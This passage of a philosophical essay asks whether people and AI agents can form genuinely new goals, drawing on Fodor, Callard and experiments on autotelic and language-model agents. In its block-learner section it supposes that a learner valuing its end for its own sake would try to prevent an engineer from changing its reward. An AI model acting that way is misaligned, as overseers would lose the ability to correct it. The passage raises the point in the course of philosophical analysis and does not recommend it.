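They may also come from earlier learning, as with chunking. Suppose the learner has ten equally likely symbols, so each choice of symbol takes about 3.32 bits and a six-symbol goal takes 19.9. If the learner names each half of the goal, it has twelve symbols and each choice takes 3.58 bits, but the goal now takes only two symbols, or 7.2 bits. However, the learner first had to pick which groups to name. There are 1,000 possible groups of three symbols, so picking two took 2 × 9.97 bits, which is also 19.9. Chunking let the learner take in most of the information earlier and reuse it later, but did not reduce the information needed to reach the goal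 the first time.

It is less clear whether thinking can supply information. Rule and Piantadosi cite a result that computation can only rearrange or delete information, not create it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is misleading about learners with limited computing power. AlphaZero used no human games and learned from the rules of the game and a training procedure, both of which are short. By the standard measures it learned almost no information, yet it ended up with a large network that plays better than any person.

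A puzzle of Turing's shows the difference on a small scale. He asks for a number between 50 and 200 that is equal to the square of the sum of its digits. Only 81 fits, so the question already determines the answer, and an unlimited reasoner would need no further information. But someone who has not worked it out does not know the answer, and if she treats all 149 numbers as equally likely, identifying the right one would take about 7.2 bits of information. If she wants to write down the solution, she can form the more specific goal of writing "81" by thinking alone.

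R does not measure how much of a goal came from outside the agent, because Rule and Piantadosi use "environment" for any source outside the mechanism that selects concepts, including the learner's own memory and imagination. So a goal somebody recalls from her own earlier plans can have the same R as one she takes from an advertisement. To tell whether a goal is her own work, one would have to trace where the information came from.

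### Whether universality rules out new goals

If an agent is universal and can use all its computing power to frame goals, it can already express any goal whose test is a computation on information it has. Such a goal, like having as many red blocks as blue, cannot be new to the agent in expression. Learning to count would make it new only in reach.

But an agent can run on universal machinery without being able to use it in this way. The block learner could be a program on an ordinary laptop, which would be universal if it had unlimited memory, and still have no statement for equal numbers. By Carey's standard of what a learner can actually use, the laptop's other abilities do not count. Rule and Piantadosi say that their main claim is about everything a mind can compute, not only its concepts, though they also think that people can form a concept of seemingly any computation. An adult who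 can write a program to test for a goal is a good example in their favor. It is still unknown whether a child who cannot yet count can use her computing power this way, so her goal of fetching exactly seven spoons may still be new in expression.

Universality also does not give an agent new senses. Suppose the block learner has a notepad and can run any program, but has no scales. It can write a program that finds the larger of two numbers. An engineer could connect this program to scales, and the learner could use it to find the heavier block, or she could connect it to a thermometer, and the learner could use it to find the hotter one. The computation is the same in both cases, so something else must make one goal about weight and the other about heat. Rule and Piantadosi say their argument does not depend on any theory of what gives concepts their content. But on Fodor's theory, a concept's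 content depends on what causes it, and a universal mind could get a new concept from a new connection with the world. The goal of putting the heaviest block at the bottom could then be new in expression even for a universal learner.

In *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, Perfors (2012) argues more broadly against this kind of novelty. She compares a learner to a typewriter with endless paper. It could produce *The Tempest*, but nobody can read a copy until somebody has typed it. She calls the documents the typewriter could produce its latent space and those already typed its explicit space. Learning moves hypotheses from the latent space to the explicit one. Any explanation of how a new hypothesis could enter the latent space would describe a process, and everything that process could produce would form a larger latent space. So a hypothesis from outside every such space would have to appear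 at random, without explanation. Perfors concludes that Fodor's point is "true but trivial".

This is a good reason to allow a new goal to have an explanation. But the process that adds a goal may lie partly outside the learner. The engineer who installs the scales has reasons for doing so, and someone could list all the instruments she might have installed. That list describes what the learner and the engineer could do together. Before she came, the learner could not use any of those instruments to state a goal.

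### Whether the dispute is only about words

Rule and Piantadosi think the debate becomes purely verbal if everything in a learner's closure counts as an innate concept. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers describes how to test whether a dispute is verbal by banning the disputed word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree about any part of it. People who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to disagree about once they stop using the word "planet", but people who argue about whether somebody is a murderer can still disagree about what he did without using the word "murderer".

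Suppose two people argue about whether the child who followed the spiral had a new goal. They are arguing only about words if they would agree, without using "new" or "possess", that the child could already think about spirals and stickers but had never thought of reaching stickers by going round a spiral.

In the case of the seven spoons, by contrast, two people could still disagree without those words about whether the child could have used "not" and "some" to define exactly seven before she learned to count. Rey argues in *Innate and Learned* (2014) that evidence about when children start to use a concept probably does not bear on expressive power. But evidence about what logic they can use would, as Carey allows. The two sides of the dispute also make different predictions, because if a child could already build such definitions, an experimenter might be able to teach her one without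 teaching her to count.

### Bits and understanding

A program with one button for *The Hobbit* possesses nearly all of the text without understanding any of it. Rule and Piantadosi can reply that the text is not the concept, but their formula gives no condition that a concept must meet for somebody to understand it.

Nonsense can also score highly. A string of 489,000 random letters contains about 2.3 million bits, nearly four times as many as *The Hobbit*, because nothing in it is predictable. A program with a button for that string would therefore possess far more bits than one with a button for the book. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that separates randomness from the structure that a learner with limited computing power can use. By their measure, a picture of an animal contains a good deal of structure, but shuffling its pixels removes almost all of it. The measure comes closer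 to capturing what a learner could understand, though they say it does not show whether the structure is useful for any particular task.

For short goals, T is also hard to measure precisely. It is often measured by the length of the shortest program that produces an object, but that length depends on the programming language. Finzi and colleagues note that the lengths in any two universal languages differ by at most a constant, however long the object is. A constant of 200 bits would hardly matter for a novel, but it would be several times the length of a goal that takes 24 bits.

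Even with the language fixed, the formula can assign a higher degree of possession to the learner with the narrower grasp of a goal. Suppose two block learners each pick their favourite goal half the time, so R is 1 bit for both. One wants equal numbers of red and blue blocks, however many there are. The other has the six-case version, which works only for up to ten blocks. The six-case goal takes longer to state, so its T is larger and the second learner's degree of possession is higher.

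## Whether a new final end can be the agent's own work

A programmer who writes chess software may recognise checkmate and be able to state the aim of the game more exactly than most players, but never have cared who wins. If she later comes to love chess, she gains a final end that is new in motivation, though she may need no new concepts. The replies to Fodor help to explain how she could represent the goal of winning at chess, but not how she could come to want it, or whether coming to want it could be something she did rather than something that happened to her.

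### A dilemma about new values

*The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (Strawson, 1994) gives a reason to doubt that a new final end could be the agent's own work. What people do when they act for a reason depends on what they are like mentally. To be ultimately responsible for what she does, an agent would have to have chosen to be the way she is mentally. But she could make that choice only by using principles of choice, such as preferences or ideals. To be responsible for those principles, she would have to have chosen them too, using earlier principles, and so on without end.

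Strawson uses "ultimate responsibility" to mean the kind of responsibility that could make it just to send people to heaven or hell. He accepts that people can change themselves, but thinks that how they try to change and how well they succeed depend on heredity and earlier experience. Chance does not make them ultimately responsible either, because nobody is responsible for a random event.

Callard (2018) turns this into a dilemma about values in *The Problem of Self-Creation*. If a new value follows from values a person already has, she has only worked out what she was committed to, and the value is not really new. If it does not follow from them, she acquired it by accident or through outside influence, so acquiring it was not her own doing.

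In Callard's schematic case, someone values E and comes to value M as a means to E. Suppose the programmer takes up chess because it is the only thing her father will do with her. Chess is M, time with her father is E, and she has found a new means to an old end. The change looks bigger if she used to despise chess, but then we need to know why she did not give up on E instead. If she cared about her father more than she disliked chess, her old values determined her choice. If nothing determined it, she took up chess on a whim. Callard allows that working out the consequences of a value can take years and change how a person acts and feels. But this does not explain how she came to value E.

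This dilemma has the same form as Fodor's argument. In both, a rational change produces nothing new, and a change that produces something new, such as acquiring a concept from a blow to the head, does not result from reasoning.

Fodor counts a concept as old if the learner could compose it, whereas Callard counts a value as old if the person's other values commit her to it, which is a much stricter condition. The block learner can state both the goal of having a red block on a blue one and the goal of having no red block on a blue one, but wanting the first does not commit it to wanting the second. So a goal can be in the learner's closure without following from anything the learner wants.

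The replies to Fodor therefore help little here. An engineer who installs scales lets the learner state goals about weight but gives it no reason to care about weight. Fodor's argument can also stop at innate concepts, but innate values would not satisfy Strawson, because nobody chooses the values she is born with.

### Endorsing or cultivating a value

Callard denies that people can acquire a value by stepping back and approving of it. She agrees that people judge their own desires in this way, as in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a willing drug addict, who approves of his craving, and an unwilling one, who rejects it.

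She imagines having exactly three values, V1, V2 and V3. If she asks whether V1 is valuable, she will judge it partly by V1, which biases the answer. She can leave V1 out by asking whether someone who valued only V2 and V3 should also value V1. But if the answer is no, she learns nothing about what she should value, because unlike that person she already values V1.

She could instead ask how well a value fits with all her other values. A feminist who is indifferent to politics might conclude that she ought to value a certain kind of activism. Callard replies that this is only a judgement about what she ought to value, and that she may remain indifferent. Beliefs may be different, since someone who judges that she ought to believe something may already believe it. But valuing involves feelings, and judging that one ought to have a feeling does not tend to produce it.

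This seems right about loving chess, but not about every goal. A child can adopt the goal of following a spiral just by deciding to, and drop it five minutes later. Callard's argument is about lasting changes in what a person cares about.

Another answer is that people can work to give themselves a value. Callard calls this self-cultivation, and gives the example of someone who joins a gym for her health and expects to come to like exercise. The philosopher Jean Hampton described an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown as a teenager. His parents discouraged him, and he worked in computers and then on Wall Street before he quit and went to clown school. Hampton took this to be a case of a man shaping himself, but Callard points out that he had wanted to be a clown all along.

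Joseph Raz compared taking up a goal to making a promise, which creates a reason that did not exist before. If a father promises his son fireworks, he may have a duty to provide them, even if the promise was unwise. Callard asks why the father made the promise. Either his earlier values explain it or he made it arbitrarily, so the dilemma returns. She says much the same about Sartre's example of a young man who has to choose between staying with his mother and fighting for his country. If he already cared deeply about both, he acts on a value he had before, whichever he chooses.

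### Reasons with two faces

Callard herself thinks people often pursue something whose value they only partly grasp. She calls this aspiration, and one of her main examples is a student in a music appreciation class. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls two such students Brad and Jane. Brad wants a good grade and does not mind whether he learns to appreciate music. Jane also wants a good grade, but would reject any way of getting one that did not help her appreciate music. She does not appreciate it much yet. She has to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony, and she cannot say to her own satisfaction what she hopes to get out of the class.

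Callard calls Jane's reason for listening proleptic, or anticipatory. One part of it is what appeals to Jane now, such as the grade. The other part is the value of music itself, which she will see fully only if she becomes the person she hopes to be. Callard (2016) argues in *Proleptic Reasons* that such reasons are a problem for internalism, the view that a person has reason to do only what she could arrive at by reasoning from her current desires. When Jane learns to value something new, she is not satisfying the values she already has.

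Callard escapes the dilemma by separating two requirements. The standards for the earlier self and the later self must be connected, or the change would be random. The later self must also have a value that does not depend on the earlier self's values, or the change would bring nothing new. These requirements conflict only if the earlier self sets the standard for the later one, and Callard thinks the later self sets the standard for the earlier one. Jane judges her listening against a music lover's and finds that it falls short. Pinching herself to stay awake at a concert makes sense as a step towards listening without needing to pinch herself, even though it is not a way of appreciating music.

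Jane's present desires cause her to go to concerts, and the concerts change her. Her later self only provides a standard for judging those desires, so the account does not require the future to cause the past. Until Jane meets that standard, she has to rely on other people to tell her how she is doing, much like a child with the placeholder goal of fetching "seven" spoons.

But a later self does not set the standard just because it comes later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune. He fears that he will then lose his ideals, and tells his wife to regard him as dead if he does. The rich man he may become might be content, but that gives the young man no reason to become like him.

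Callard can answer that the young Russian is not trying to become that man, whereas Jane is trying to become a music lover. But then the later self's authority comes partly from the earlier Jane's sense that music has something to offer her. Callard calls this sense an inkling and accepts that it can begin by accident, as when someone happens to move to Osaka and discovers how good the food is. So the inkling may not be the person's own doing, but she herself does the years of work needed to turn it into a passion.

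Strawson could reply that her willingness to do the work also came from heredity and experience. That is true, but by this standard a table would not be its carpenter's own work either, since she did not create all the talent and patience that went into it. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that common-sense ideas about responsibility partly support the demand for self-creation and partly contradict it. Callard's account may explain how a new value can be someone's own work in the way a table is the carpenter's, but it does not show that the person is the value's ultimate source.

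### Whether ordinary reasons are enough

Katsafanas agrees that people try to acquire new values but doubts that this requires a special kind of reason. He once detested running, but liked being outside, clearing his mind and having a challenge. He tried to make himself enjoy running, and succeeded. It became easier, and he found new things to like about it, such as a sense of control over his fatigue. At every stage he had ordinary reasons to go for a run, although the reasons changed.

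He also doesn't think it matters that Jane's two reasons do not simply add up. Good athletes want both to win and to be challenged. They would not be satisfied by beating children, or by making life difficult for themselves with rocks in their socks. Their two desires combine into a desire for strong but beatable opponents, and explaining this doesn't require a new theory of reasons. Jane may be unable to say exactly what is good about music, but people seldom understand their goals completely. She can say that music seems valuable to her, or that people she respects love it and she wants to know why.

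Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, finds Callard's student hard to recognise because she seems to take so little pleasure in music. Wolfson offers two other descriptions of her. She may have heard something that intrigued her and want to hear more in it, or she may have no real interest in music but feel guilty about not appreciating something she believes is good. Either way, she already has a reason that explains why she takes the class. Wolfson compares her to someone who wants to try liver and onions without knowing what they taste like. The student already partly grasps music's value, so there is no need to appeal to a reason she will fully grasp only later.

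These seem to be good grounds for doing without proleptic reasons. Jane's existing curiosity, or her respect for other people's taste, can explain why she took the class without committing her to loving music. She could have been just as curious and ended up bored. In the same way, Katsafanas's wish for a clear head gave him a reason to run but did not commit him to valuing running for its own sake. Appealing to such old values does not bring back the first half of the dilemma, because an old value can explain why a person starts something without containing the value she ends up with.

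Callard would probably class Katsafanas's running as self-cultivation, because he wanted from the start to enjoy it. But he valued running at first for what it brought him, and only later for its own sake. The change was his own work in the sense that he set out to bring it about and did so.

Katsafanas also notices that all of Callard's aspirants have models to follow. Jane can learn from people who already love music, but nobody could have shown Gareth Wild the value of parking in every space of one supermarket car park. If he came to value this for its own sake, he could have done so out of curiosity or enjoyment, but not by trusting people who already valued it. Even when there are models, a person may not need much teaching. Wolfson mentions Paul Pena, a blind blues musician who heard music from Tuva, taught himself throat singing and the Tuvan language, and eventually went there.

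### New ends as versions of vaguer ones

Some new ends may be more specific versions of old ones, a view Callard discusses and associates with the philosophers David Wiggins and Henry Richardson. For example, somebody who wants an entertaining evening has to decide whether it should be exciting or relaxing before she can arrange it. A politician who wants a public transport system for Paris that takes everyone from door to door without transfers has to make the idea more concrete before engineers can start on it.

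Making an end more specific adds something to it. Wanting to be entertained does not commit anyone to chess over cards, so a person who settles on chess has done more than work out a consequence of what she wanted. But Callard thinks Jane's case is different. Someone who wants an entertaining evening can finish her work in the afternoon, knowing exactly why she is doing it, and decide later how to spend the evening. Jane cannot decide what is valuable about music before she starts listening, because she finds that out by listening.

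We can test whether a more specific end has become a final end by asking whether the agent still pursues it when it stops serving the vaguer one. Suppose the programmer takes up chess for entertainment. If she drops it as soon as it bores her, it was only a way of being entertained, but if she keeps playing through a dull year because she cares about the game, chess has become an end in itself. Specification explains why she chose chess, but not why it came to matter to her apart from the entertainment.

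### Choosing what one cannot yet value

Jane can change gradually, but some choices seem to require people to commit all at once. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. A friend who has accepted says that you will love being a vampire but cannot understand its value until you become one. You cannot tell whether the friend was right to accept or whether the change has distorted what he wants.

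Paul thinks that having a first child is similar. It teaches people what being a parent is like, which no description could have taught them, and it may also change what they care about most. Paul calls an experience that does both transformative. Tasting a durian for the first time, an example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, also teaches people something no description could, but it is unlikely to change their lives.

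Standard decision theory needs a value for each outcome. For example, a bet with a 50 per cent chance of winning $105 and a 50 per cent chance of losing $100 has an expected value of 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100 = $2.50. Someone who wants to decide whether to have a child based on what parenthood would be like for her does not know what value to give that outcome. She also has to decide whether to judge it by her present preferences or by the ones she would have afterwards.

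Several philosophers think that people can know enough to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, who imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience but cannot describe it. Looking seems rational, even without knowing what the experience will be like. Paul answers that a person who looked would not be choosing based on what the experience is like, and that people need to assess the value for themselves in such personal decisions.

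Paul suggests choosing for the sake of discovery, by asking whether you want to find out what the new life is like and who you would become. This would make the decision your own, but not necessarily the ends that result from it. A woman who has a child to find out what parenthood is like, and then cares about the child more than anything else, did not choose that end for its value, because she could not yet see it. Callard adds that a wish to discover something does not explain why we should prefer one discovery to another.

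Callard thinks people rarely leap into parenthood in this way. They think and learn about it for a long time, so the decision comes partway through a longer change. But a gradual change is not always a person's own work either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of love, which may start with a smile, then coffee, then dinner. Decades later, the couple may care about things that neither could have imagined at the start. They chose every step without aiming at this result.

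### A learner with a fixed reward

Suppose the block learner again gets a reward of 1 for putting a red block on a blue one, but can now also state and pursue this goal. As before, it learns to slide a blue block to the middle first, and its estimate for sliding reaches 0.9. Sliding is a new means, like M in Callard's example. If the engineer stops the reward, the estimate for stacking falls to 0 on the next attempt. On the attempt after that, the error for sliding is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, so that estimate falls to 0 too. While the reward stays fixed, this kind of training can give the learner new means, some very surprising, but no new final end.

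Now suppose the engineer changes the reward, so that only putting a blue block on a red one earns it. Whether the learner gets a new final end depends on what it wanted before. If it wanted reward as such, then putting red on blue was only a means, and putting blue on red is another. If it wanted red on blue for its own sake and now wants blue on red for its own sake, its final end is new, but the change is the engineer's work. If the learner can plan, we could tell these cases apart by warning it of the change in advance. A learner that wanted reward as such would not mind if blue-on-red stacks were just as easy to build, whereas one that wanted red on blue for its own sake would try to prevent the change.

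Suppose the learner can rewrite its own reward. It wants red-on-blue stacks for their own sake, and expects to build ten stacks tomorrow of whichever kind is then rewarded. It judges its options by its current reward. Keeping that reward scores 10 and switching to blue on red scores 0, so the learner doesn't switch. If a faulty circuit makes it switch, it gets a new final end by accident.

But suppose the engineer promises to build twenty red-on-blue stacks herself if the learner switches. Switching now scores 20 by the current reward, so the learner switches. From then on it wants blue on red for its own sake, even if the engineer breaks her promise. Its old end explains why it switched, but the new end does not follow from the old one and competes with it. The learner gave itself this new final end for a reason, so a changed reward can be the learner's own work in a modest sense.

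Callard could fairly object that the learner has not learned to value anything. It did not switch because of anything good about blue-on-red stacks, whereas Jane's love of music is a response to music. Judging the switch by the later self's standard would not help the learner, because a switch to any reward looks good when judged by that reward. Switching to a reward for blue on red scores 10 by that reward, but switching to a reward for clearing the table would also score well by its own standard. Jane can tell her possible later selves apart because she already has some feeling for music.

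The learner would come closer to Jane, as Wolfson describes her, if the engineer added two rules. One would give it a small reward for building kinds of stack it had seldom built before. The other would give any kind of stack its own permanent reward once the learner had built a hundred of that kind. The learner could then start on a new kind of stack out of something like curiosity, and keep building it for its own sake after the novelty had worn off. This new final end would be something that happened to the learner if it did not know about the second rule, but if it knew about the rule and built the hundred stacks in order to come to want them, the end would be its own work in much the same way as Katsafanas's love of running was his.

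## What people and machines that set their own goals show

The engineer knows which concepts and rewards the block learner has, so she can check whether its goals are new. With real people and machines, we first have to find out what they could already represent and what they already wanted. So it matters both who supplied the vocabulary for a goal and who put the goal together.

### Games in a simulated bedroom

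Davidson and colleagues represent goals as small scoring programs. To collect examples, they asked people to explore a simulation of a child's bedroom, full of balls, blocks and furniture, and invent a game for one player with a way of keeping score. This produced 98 usable games, such as bouncing a ball off a wall and catching it, or stacking five kinds of block in a fixed order.

Most of the games reused a few familiar parts. The programs contained 126 different structures, such as the condition that the player is holding an object, and the five most common accounted for 47.5 per cent of all uses. But half of the structures appeared only once. People also kept to physically sensible actions, such as throwing balls and stacking blocks, and never proposed stacking balls.

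One small language can express all 98 games, but this does not show that the players composed their goals from a fixed set of primitives. The language fits partly because Davidson and colleagues developed it while reading the games. They started with an existing language for planning problems, found that it had no equivalent for some of what people described, and kept revising the grammar as they translated more games. They also left out six games as unclear and two as too complicated.

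A fairer test would freeze the language, collect games from new people and count how many the language cannot express. Even then, a game it could not express might only reveal a gap in the researchers' language. Adults have usually had concepts like BALL and BOUNCE since childhood, so they probably already had the concepts needed to express their games.

Davidson and colleagues also built a program that invents games in this language. It gives each game g a score,

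f(g) = θ · φ(g),

where φ(g) lists 89 features of the game and θ gives the weight of each feature. To set the weights, they made 1,024 damaged copies of every human game by deleting part of it and filling the gap at random, then trained the program to score the originals higher. The program has an archive with 2,000 slots, each for a different mix of activities. It starts with random games, repeatedly makes a random change to one of them, and keeps the result if its slot is empty or if it scores higher than the game already there.

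The human games fell into only 47 of the slots. When 100 other people rated a selection of games on seven measures, their ratings of the human games and of the program's games from those 47 slots did not differ significantly on any measure. They rated the program's games from the other 1,953 slots as harder to understand, less fun and less human-like than the human games, though not significantly less creative. In one of these games, the player is supposed to throw golf balls into a bin but loses four points for each one that ends up there.

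The program's games, like the block learner's randomly generated goals, can be new in reach but not in expression. They are not new in motivation either, because the program does not try to win them. Composition alone explains little of the program's success. Games that Davidson and colleagues drew straight from the grammar were much worse. The full program did better because it used a score based on what 98 people had chosen to play.

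### Recombining descriptions

IMAGINE was an early agent that set itself goals in words, though it started without knowing any. In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), it controlled a simulated hand that could move around, pick things up, and make animals and plants grow by bringing them supplies. After each attempt, a scripted partner described what the agent had done in phrases such as "grow red lion". The agent stored these descriptions as goals and learned to tell whether it had achieved them.

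It then made up more goals by swapping words. If it had heard both "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treated "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable, so "grasp green tree" gave it the goal "grow green tree". Fewer than half of the goals it made up were achievable. For example, it tried to grow furniture by bringing supplies to it, which Colas and colleagues compare to a child trying to feed a doll.

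The agent learned from some of these goals. The partner had described growing animals, which need food or water, but never growing plants, which need water. At first the agent brought plants food as often as water. Once it began setting itself the goal of growing plants, the test it had learned for growing rewarded it only for bringing water, and it gradually brought more water. On goals that the partner never mentioned, agents that made up goals succeeded 76 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for agents that did not.

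*Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) calls such goals novel and creative because the agent's tutor did not mention them. But the tutor had used every word in them, and swapping words never produces a new word. "Grow green tree" was in the agent's closure as soon as the agent knew the words, and the agent could reach it with a single swap.

The agent has a better claim to newness in expression at the earlier stage, when it learned what the words applied to. It could sense each object's type, colour and size, but had to learn from the partner's descriptions which types were animals, much as Carey's children give meaning to words they first learned as sounds. Before the first description, the agent had no goals in words, and its makers had it aim at random strings of numbers. This seems to favour Carey. A defender of the argument about goals could reply that "animal" only stands for a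 list of types that the agent could detect all along, but being able to detect a type is different from being able to use it in a goal.

### Goals written as code

Newer systems use a language model, which has a huge vocabulary before it sets its first goal. A 2024 workshop paper by Pourcel and colleagues, *Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL*, describes a system in which a language model writes each goal as code that tests for success, and a separate agent learns to achieve it. In preliminary experiments, more of its goals were learnable than of those generated by an adapted version of an earlier system, OMNI-EPIC.

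*CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) takes the idea much further by having a language model read a video game's source code and propose skills, each written as a short program. The program for making a stone pickaxe checks whether the player has wood and stone and is near a crafting table. If any of these is missing, the program switches to an earlier skill that supplies it. It gives a reward once the player has the pickaxe. A neural network trains on each proposed skill, and the skill stays in the archive only if the network's success rate rises by at least five percentage points.

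The first game was Craftax-Classic, in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. Bornemann and colleagues tested the network on 22 achievements, after removing all references to them from the code given to the language model. Its median success rate was 94.8 per cent, compared with 15.8 per cent for the better of two earlier systems. In a longer run on a larger version of the game, the system found about 90 skills. On four difficult sets of tasks, the network scored 50.5 overall, compared with 47.9 for a network trained on the game's own rewards and then on each set.

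One of the skills was to walk to the edge of the lit area in a dark mine. A later skill added placing a torch there. By alternating between the two, the network explored the mine, although nobody had asked it to.

The game's programmers had supplied the ideas of torches and light, and Bornemann and colleagues supplied a list of skill categories for the language model to use. The model's training supplied much of the rest. In a simulated kitchen, the model received only the starting state, not the source code, and the network still reached a median success rate of 66.7 per cent on 98 tasks. But Bornemann and colleagues found that when the model had less information about a game, performance depended heavily on what the model had learned in training.

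The language model writes its goals in Python, a universal programming language, so it could express any computable test on the game's data from the start. The reply from universal computation therefore fits this system better than a child who cannot yet count. The skills are more likely to be new in the sense that they expand what the system can reach in practice. When Bornemann and colleagues had the language model spell out every step of each skill instead of referring to earlier skills, it made more mistakes, and median success in Craftax-Classic fell to 38.9 per cent. Part of the fall occurred because the network was less able to adjust its plan as it went along, but the rest suggests that the archive of earlier skills works like chunking.

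The network receives a code for the current skill and a reward for completing it, but it does not write or test any goals. The language model therefore plays the same role for the network as the engineer does for the block learner. If this system sets its own goals, it does so only as a whole.

### Models that write their own training problems

Some language models write the problems they train on. In Absolute Zero, a system described in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026), one model both proposes and solves programming tasks, and a computer checks the answers by running the code.

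Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, studied a system with two copies of a model. One proposes mathematics problems and the other tries to solve each problem ten times. If a is the share of attempts that agree with the most common answer, the proposer's basic reward is

min(a, 1 − a)

when a is between 0.3 and 0.7, and zero otherwise. A problem on which six attempts agree earns 0.4, while one on which nine agree earns nothing because it is too easy.

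The proposer could have written an enormous range of problems, but it soon settled on a few templates. Nearly all of this narrowing happened between the first and second of five rounds. Dineen and colleagues countered it by blocking a random 15 or 25 per cent of the proposer's vocabulary and changing the blocked words with every batch, which led the proposer to write more varied problems. Blocking 25 per cent raised the larger model's average score on six mathematics tests from 39.4 to 43.8 per cent, but lowered the smaller model's from 38.3 to 36.5.

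The proposer's problems became repetitive because training had made it much more likely to select some problems and less likely to select the rest. It could still express every problem it could before. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) reports that proposers similarly tend to favour tidy, familiar tasks over subtle metaphors and rare paradoxes.

The problems a system sets itself can still become harder. In *R-Diverse* (2026), a solver from the first round solved 55 per cent of the problems from that round but only 41 per cent of those from the fifth. The first proposer may have been unable to find the later problems, and in that sense they would be new. They are not evidence of a new final goal, because the proposer is rewarded when the solver's answers disagree, and that reward explains why it writes them.

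### Agents without a task

Agents' goal choices are easiest to compare when all the agents choose from the same list. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared five language models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions and then guessed its ingredients and their order. The people received no extra reward for learning the recipes and did not know there would be a test at the end.

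People spread their choices widely across the six potions. Entropy, a measure of variety, is 0 for a player who always chooses the same potion and ln 6, or about 1.79, for one who chooses all six equally often. People averaged 1.67, equivalent to choosing equally among about 5.3 potions. They chose the same potion twice in a row 54 per cent of the time.

Most of the models repeated themselves more than people did, and runs of the same model were much alike. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B brewed their chosen potion successfully more often than people did, but their scores dropped in the final test because they had kept making potions they already knew. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved most like people and learned nearly all the recipes, though its choices were still less varied than theirs. Asking models to reason step by step or to imitate the student participants made little difference. These models are no longer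 the strongest, but Molinaro and colleagues reached the same conclusions when the newer GPT-5.4 played the game on screen, as people had.

All six potions were on the menu, so this experiment could not produce a goal that was new in expression or reach. Szeider (2025) gave models more freedom in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, running six models three times each and telling them they could do what they wanted. GPT-5 and o3 started projects in every run. One o3 agent designed a search algorithm based on ants that leave repellent trails as well as attractive ones. Claude Opus 4.1 spent all three runs on philosophical questions about its own nature. Szeider thinks these habits probably come from the models' training data and design.

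In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to write 20 essays each on any topic they chose. Another model classified 84 per cent of the essays as contemplative, and the most common topics were memory and attention. The models' choices differed more when they had tools. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

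Some models do very little when they aren't given a task. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), models produced something or chose a task for themselves in 0 to 90 per cent of open-ended runs, depending on the model. The model at 90 per cent produced boilerplate in more than half of its runs.

The island agents that Cloos and colleagues studied were more inventive. One agent drew figures on the ground with blocks in 25 consecutive hourly sessions. It checked a list of its earlier drawings before choosing each new one, and added a sailboat to go with an anchor. Another agent reported juggling for fifty cycles, then found that it had caught the block each time before the block had really left its hands. It cancelled the record and started again with a stricter test. Since the test is part of the goal, its second goal differed from its first.

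These goals are unlikely to be new in expression, because language models are trained on text about sailboats and juggling. Six agents also discovered that a block goes much higher if they throw it in mid-jump, which the simulator's designers had not known. This let them throw a block from the ground onto the island's highest point. The discovery made that goal achievable, but the agents could have stated the goal beforehand.

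It is harder to tell whether any of these agents had a new final end. Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives do not explain many of the preferences they found. For example, models were more likely to choose the shorter of two tasks when the work was tedious than when it was creative, although companies want models that will do tedious work. The models also preferred questions that invited reflection to questions people had actually asked. But Wang and colleagues could not test the models before the later stages of training. The preferences might come from human writing or be a side effect of rewards for something else, and in either case they would not be the model's own work.

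### Tests that would separate the positions

To test whether a goal is new in expression, researchers must write down the agent's starting vocabulary and rules before it learns anything. Otherwise a critic can later add whatever primitive the new goal needs. They then need two situations that the agent could not describe differently in that vocabulary, such as two stacks that differ only in the position of the heaviest block. If the agent later rearranges one stack and leaves the other alone, it may have a goal that it could not have stated before. The teacher should also stop giving signals, such as smiles, in case the agent is only trying to get them.

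Carey's account implies that some learners could pass this test. Anyone who accepts premise 2 without restriction and applies it to the agent's starting vocabulary must predict that none will. Rule and Piantadosi's argument implies that an agent that can already write any program could pass only by getting a new source of information, such as scales.

Small agents like IMAGINE suit this test because their makers know what the agents start with, whereas nobody can list everything a large language model represents. Researchers could remove every mention of a concept from a model's training text and see whether the model later sets itself goals involving it, but other passages might still define the concept indirectly. Blocking words as the model writes, as Dineen and colleagues did, would show even less, because a model may be able to represent a goal without using its usual name.

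Newness in reach is easier to measure in machines than in people, because researchers can run many copies from the same starting point. If one copy in 1,000 sets itself a certain goal at first, and one in two does after some experience, the experience has reduced the information needed to select that goal from about 10 bits to 1. The thirteen runs on the island are too few to distinguish a fairly unusual goal from an extremely rare one.

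Researchers can also erase what an agent has learned. When Cloos and colleagues removed every mention of throwing in mid-jump from one agent's notes, the agent took 19 minutes to land a block on the highest point, up from 60 seconds. Researchers could erase a goal in the same way and see how long the agent takes to think of it again.

One test of whether an agent has a new final goal is whether it still pursues that goal when doing so no longer serves the training objective. Persistence is not enough, because a network whose training has stopped will keep behaving as before. The test also requires that the agent is still learning and knows the reward has changed, and that its usual method no longer works.

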